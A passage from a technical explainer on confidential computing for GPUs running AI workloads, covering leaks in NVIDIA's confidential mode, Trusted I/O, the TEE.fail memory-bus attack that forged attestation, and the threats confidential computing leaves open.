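| Commands to the GSP | Contents encrypted, but the host can read and alter information about the queue |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Contents encrypted, but timing may reveal the size of a transfer |
| Reports of memory errors | Contents encrypted, but the host can see when an error occurs |
| Unified virtual memory | Most data encrypted, but one set-up channel has an unprotected queue and completion signals |
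| Memory clearing | Commands signed but readable, with unprotected completion signals |
| CUDA data and programs | Unknown, because the software is closed |

None of these tests exposed a customer's model or prompts. The leaks mostly reveal what kind of operation the GPU is doing and when. The more worrying possibility is that the host might repeat, skip or reorder commands by changing the queue information, even though it can't read or forge their contents. The paper describes this as a partial loss of integrity but doesn't show that it would change a model's answers or reveal secrets.

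The largest gap is in the CUDA path, which carries the customer's model, data and GPU programs. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA fetch session keys and call encryption functions, but could only infer how it protects each kind of data. A later test supports part of their account. Asad and Grunseid copied 8.25 GiB from a GPU and counted 8.44 GiB passing through the decryption functions. This is good evidence that CUDA encrypts large copies, but it provides little evidence about smaller items such as the settings for each GPU program.

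Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team and recommended encrypting the queue information and hiding timing differences. Their paper doesn't mention a reply. They note that newer drivers use separate keys for clearing memory, one of which is still unused, and guess that NVIDIA may intend to use it to encrypt the clearing commands.

### Trusted I/O

Staging buffers cause much of the delay and most of the leaks the researchers found. A newer approach called Trusted I/O would let the GPU read and write a confidential virtual machine's private memory directly, once the customer has accepted the GPU's attestation. Hardware would encrypt the whole connection, so programmers wouldn't have to decide which data to protect.

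Intel and AMD have designed different versions of Trusted I/O for their CPUs. In Intel's TDX Connect, the CPU's trusted TDX software manages the GPU's access to private memory. AMD's SEV-TIO relies on a protected table in the IOMMU. Gu and colleagues expect Blackwell to support Trusted I/O, but NVIDIA's 590-series drivers still used staging buffers. Linux first supported the link encryption and device checks that Trusted I/O needs in version 6.19, released in February 2026.

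Direct access through Trusted I/O would also let faulty GPU firmware read the virtual machine's private memory, which it can't do at present. Customers would therefore rely even more on NVIDIA's closed code.

Researchers have proposed similar protection for other accelerators, including NPUs, where they often have more freedom to change the hardware. None of the work described here tested a confidential mode on another company's AI accelerator, so it can't show whether NVIDIA's design leaks more or less than its rivals'.

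### TEE.fail

The GPU's protection depends on the CPU's, and *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, October 2025) showed that someone with physical access to a server could break the CPU's protection. The attack used a device, built from second-hand equipment for under $1,000, that records traffic between the server's CPU and its DDR5 memory.

This traffic is encrypted, but the encryption is deterministic, so writing the same data to the same place always produces the same encrypted result. An observer can therefore tell when data repeats. The researchers used these repetitions to work out a secret key that Intel CPUs rely on for attestation. They took it from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign a statement that any computer was a genuine TDX machine.

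The attackers presented a real NVIDIA attestation from a GPU in a different computer, without breaking the GPU or extracting its key. According to Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, this worked because NVIDIA's report didn't identify which virtual machine was using the GPU. A customer would have received a forged report for the CPU and a genuine report for someone else's GPU, and both would have passed.

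The researchers demonstrated this with dstack, Phala's tool for running confidential applications. A programming notebook and a chat interface for a language model both passed NVIDIA's checks while running with no protection. An operator could have read everything users typed into them.

Tying each GPU report to one virtual machine would make borrowing a report harder, but the customer would still need the CPU's attestation to know that the virtual machine was genuine.

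AMD's CPUs were vulnerable too. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's recent Zen 5 servers, despite a feature AMD had added to stop a similar software-based attack.

### Physical attacks on rented servers

Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such physical attacks are still outside the scope of what it promises to stop. AMD gives the same reason in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) for not planning a fix. NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls, together with protections like Intel TDX, reduce the risk to GPUs. This is fair about physical controls, but TDX offers little reassurance because it is one of the protections the attack broke.

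The exclusion has a practical reason. Intel's earlier TEEs for personal computers used stronger encryption but protected only a few hundred megabytes of memory. Servers need to protect up to a terabyte, and Intel told Goodin that fuller protection would significantly raise costs. Intel also told the researchers that it can't change the encryption in existing CPUs with an update.

The exclusion of physical access is harder to defend for rented servers, because the provider has that access. A customer who buys confidential computing to avoid trusting the provider still has to trust it not to attach a device to the memory. HD Moore, founder of the security company runZero, told Goodin he was surprised that Intel and AMD would exclude physical access "when it's the entire point".

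The risk from this attack depends on who owns the server. Large cloud companies guard their data centres closely, and a hacker who takes over a hypervisor remotely can't attach anything to the memory, so confidential computing still adds a lot of protection there. However, an employee with access to the building could attempt the attack, and Goodin notes that a government might be able to order a company to carry it out.

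The risk is much greater on networks that let anyone rent out a server that passes attestation. The owner can tamper with the machine in private for as long as necessary, and attestation was supposed to protect users even from a dishonest owner. Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers, told Goodin that users cannot tell whether a server is in a reputable data centre or an attacker's basement.

Some of these networks have started to check where a server is, or to accept only CPUs known to be in secure buildings. Chuang and colleagues recommend both measures. These measures should help, but customers then have to trust whoever confirms the location.

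### Flaws that confidential computing leaves

Confidential computing works best against attacks on the host:

| Problem | Does confidential computing protect the customer's data? |
|---|---|
| An attacker controls the host or hypervisor | Mostly, though some activity remains visible |
| Someone intercepts data between the CPU and GPU | Yes, for the contents CUDA encrypts |
| NVIDIA's driver has a flaw inside the customer's virtual machine | No |
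| The customer's serving software has a flaw | No |
| NVIDIA's signed GPU firmware has a flaw | No |
| The owner attaches a device to the server's memory | No |

Confidential computing would probably have helped NHN Cloud's customers, because memory in a confidential virtual machine should have stayed encrypted even after the attacker reached the hypervisor. The attacker could still have shut the machines down or used stolen passwords to log in to customers' services.

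Confidential computing doesn't protect against flaws like the ones Wiz found in Triton. An attacker sends requests to a Triton server through the same connection as other users, and the software decrypts them inside the protected area. If a bug lets the attacker run code, that code also runs inside the protected area and can read the model and users' data. Attestation wouldn't reveal the problem, because it shows which software the machine loaded, not whether that software is safe. The provider also can't inspect the machine's memory for malware, so customers have to do their own monitoring.

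Flaws in NVIDIA's driver also remain a risk under confidential computing. As with ordinary GPU passthrough, an attacker who exploits one takes over only the virtual machine running the driver, but that machine holds the data the customer wanted to protect.

In confidential mode, the driver also has to treat the host as a potential attacker, because the host can write to the staging buffers. The GPUBreach attack worked because the driver didn't always check messages from the GPU. Encryption should stop the host from forging the contents of these messages, but the driver also has to handle the unencrypted queue information safely. Nobody has shown that a host can take over a confidential virtual machine this way.

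Some information leaks even when the system works as intended. AMD's *TDXRay* describes research in which the host traced which parts of memory an Intel TDX virtual machine was using, though not what they contained. AMD says the techniques are already known and fall outside the protections it claims for its own SEV-SNP. NVIDIA restricts precise timers and profiling tools on the GPU in confidential mode to limit similar leaks. This is sensible, but it makes it harder for customers to diagnose slow or faulty programs.
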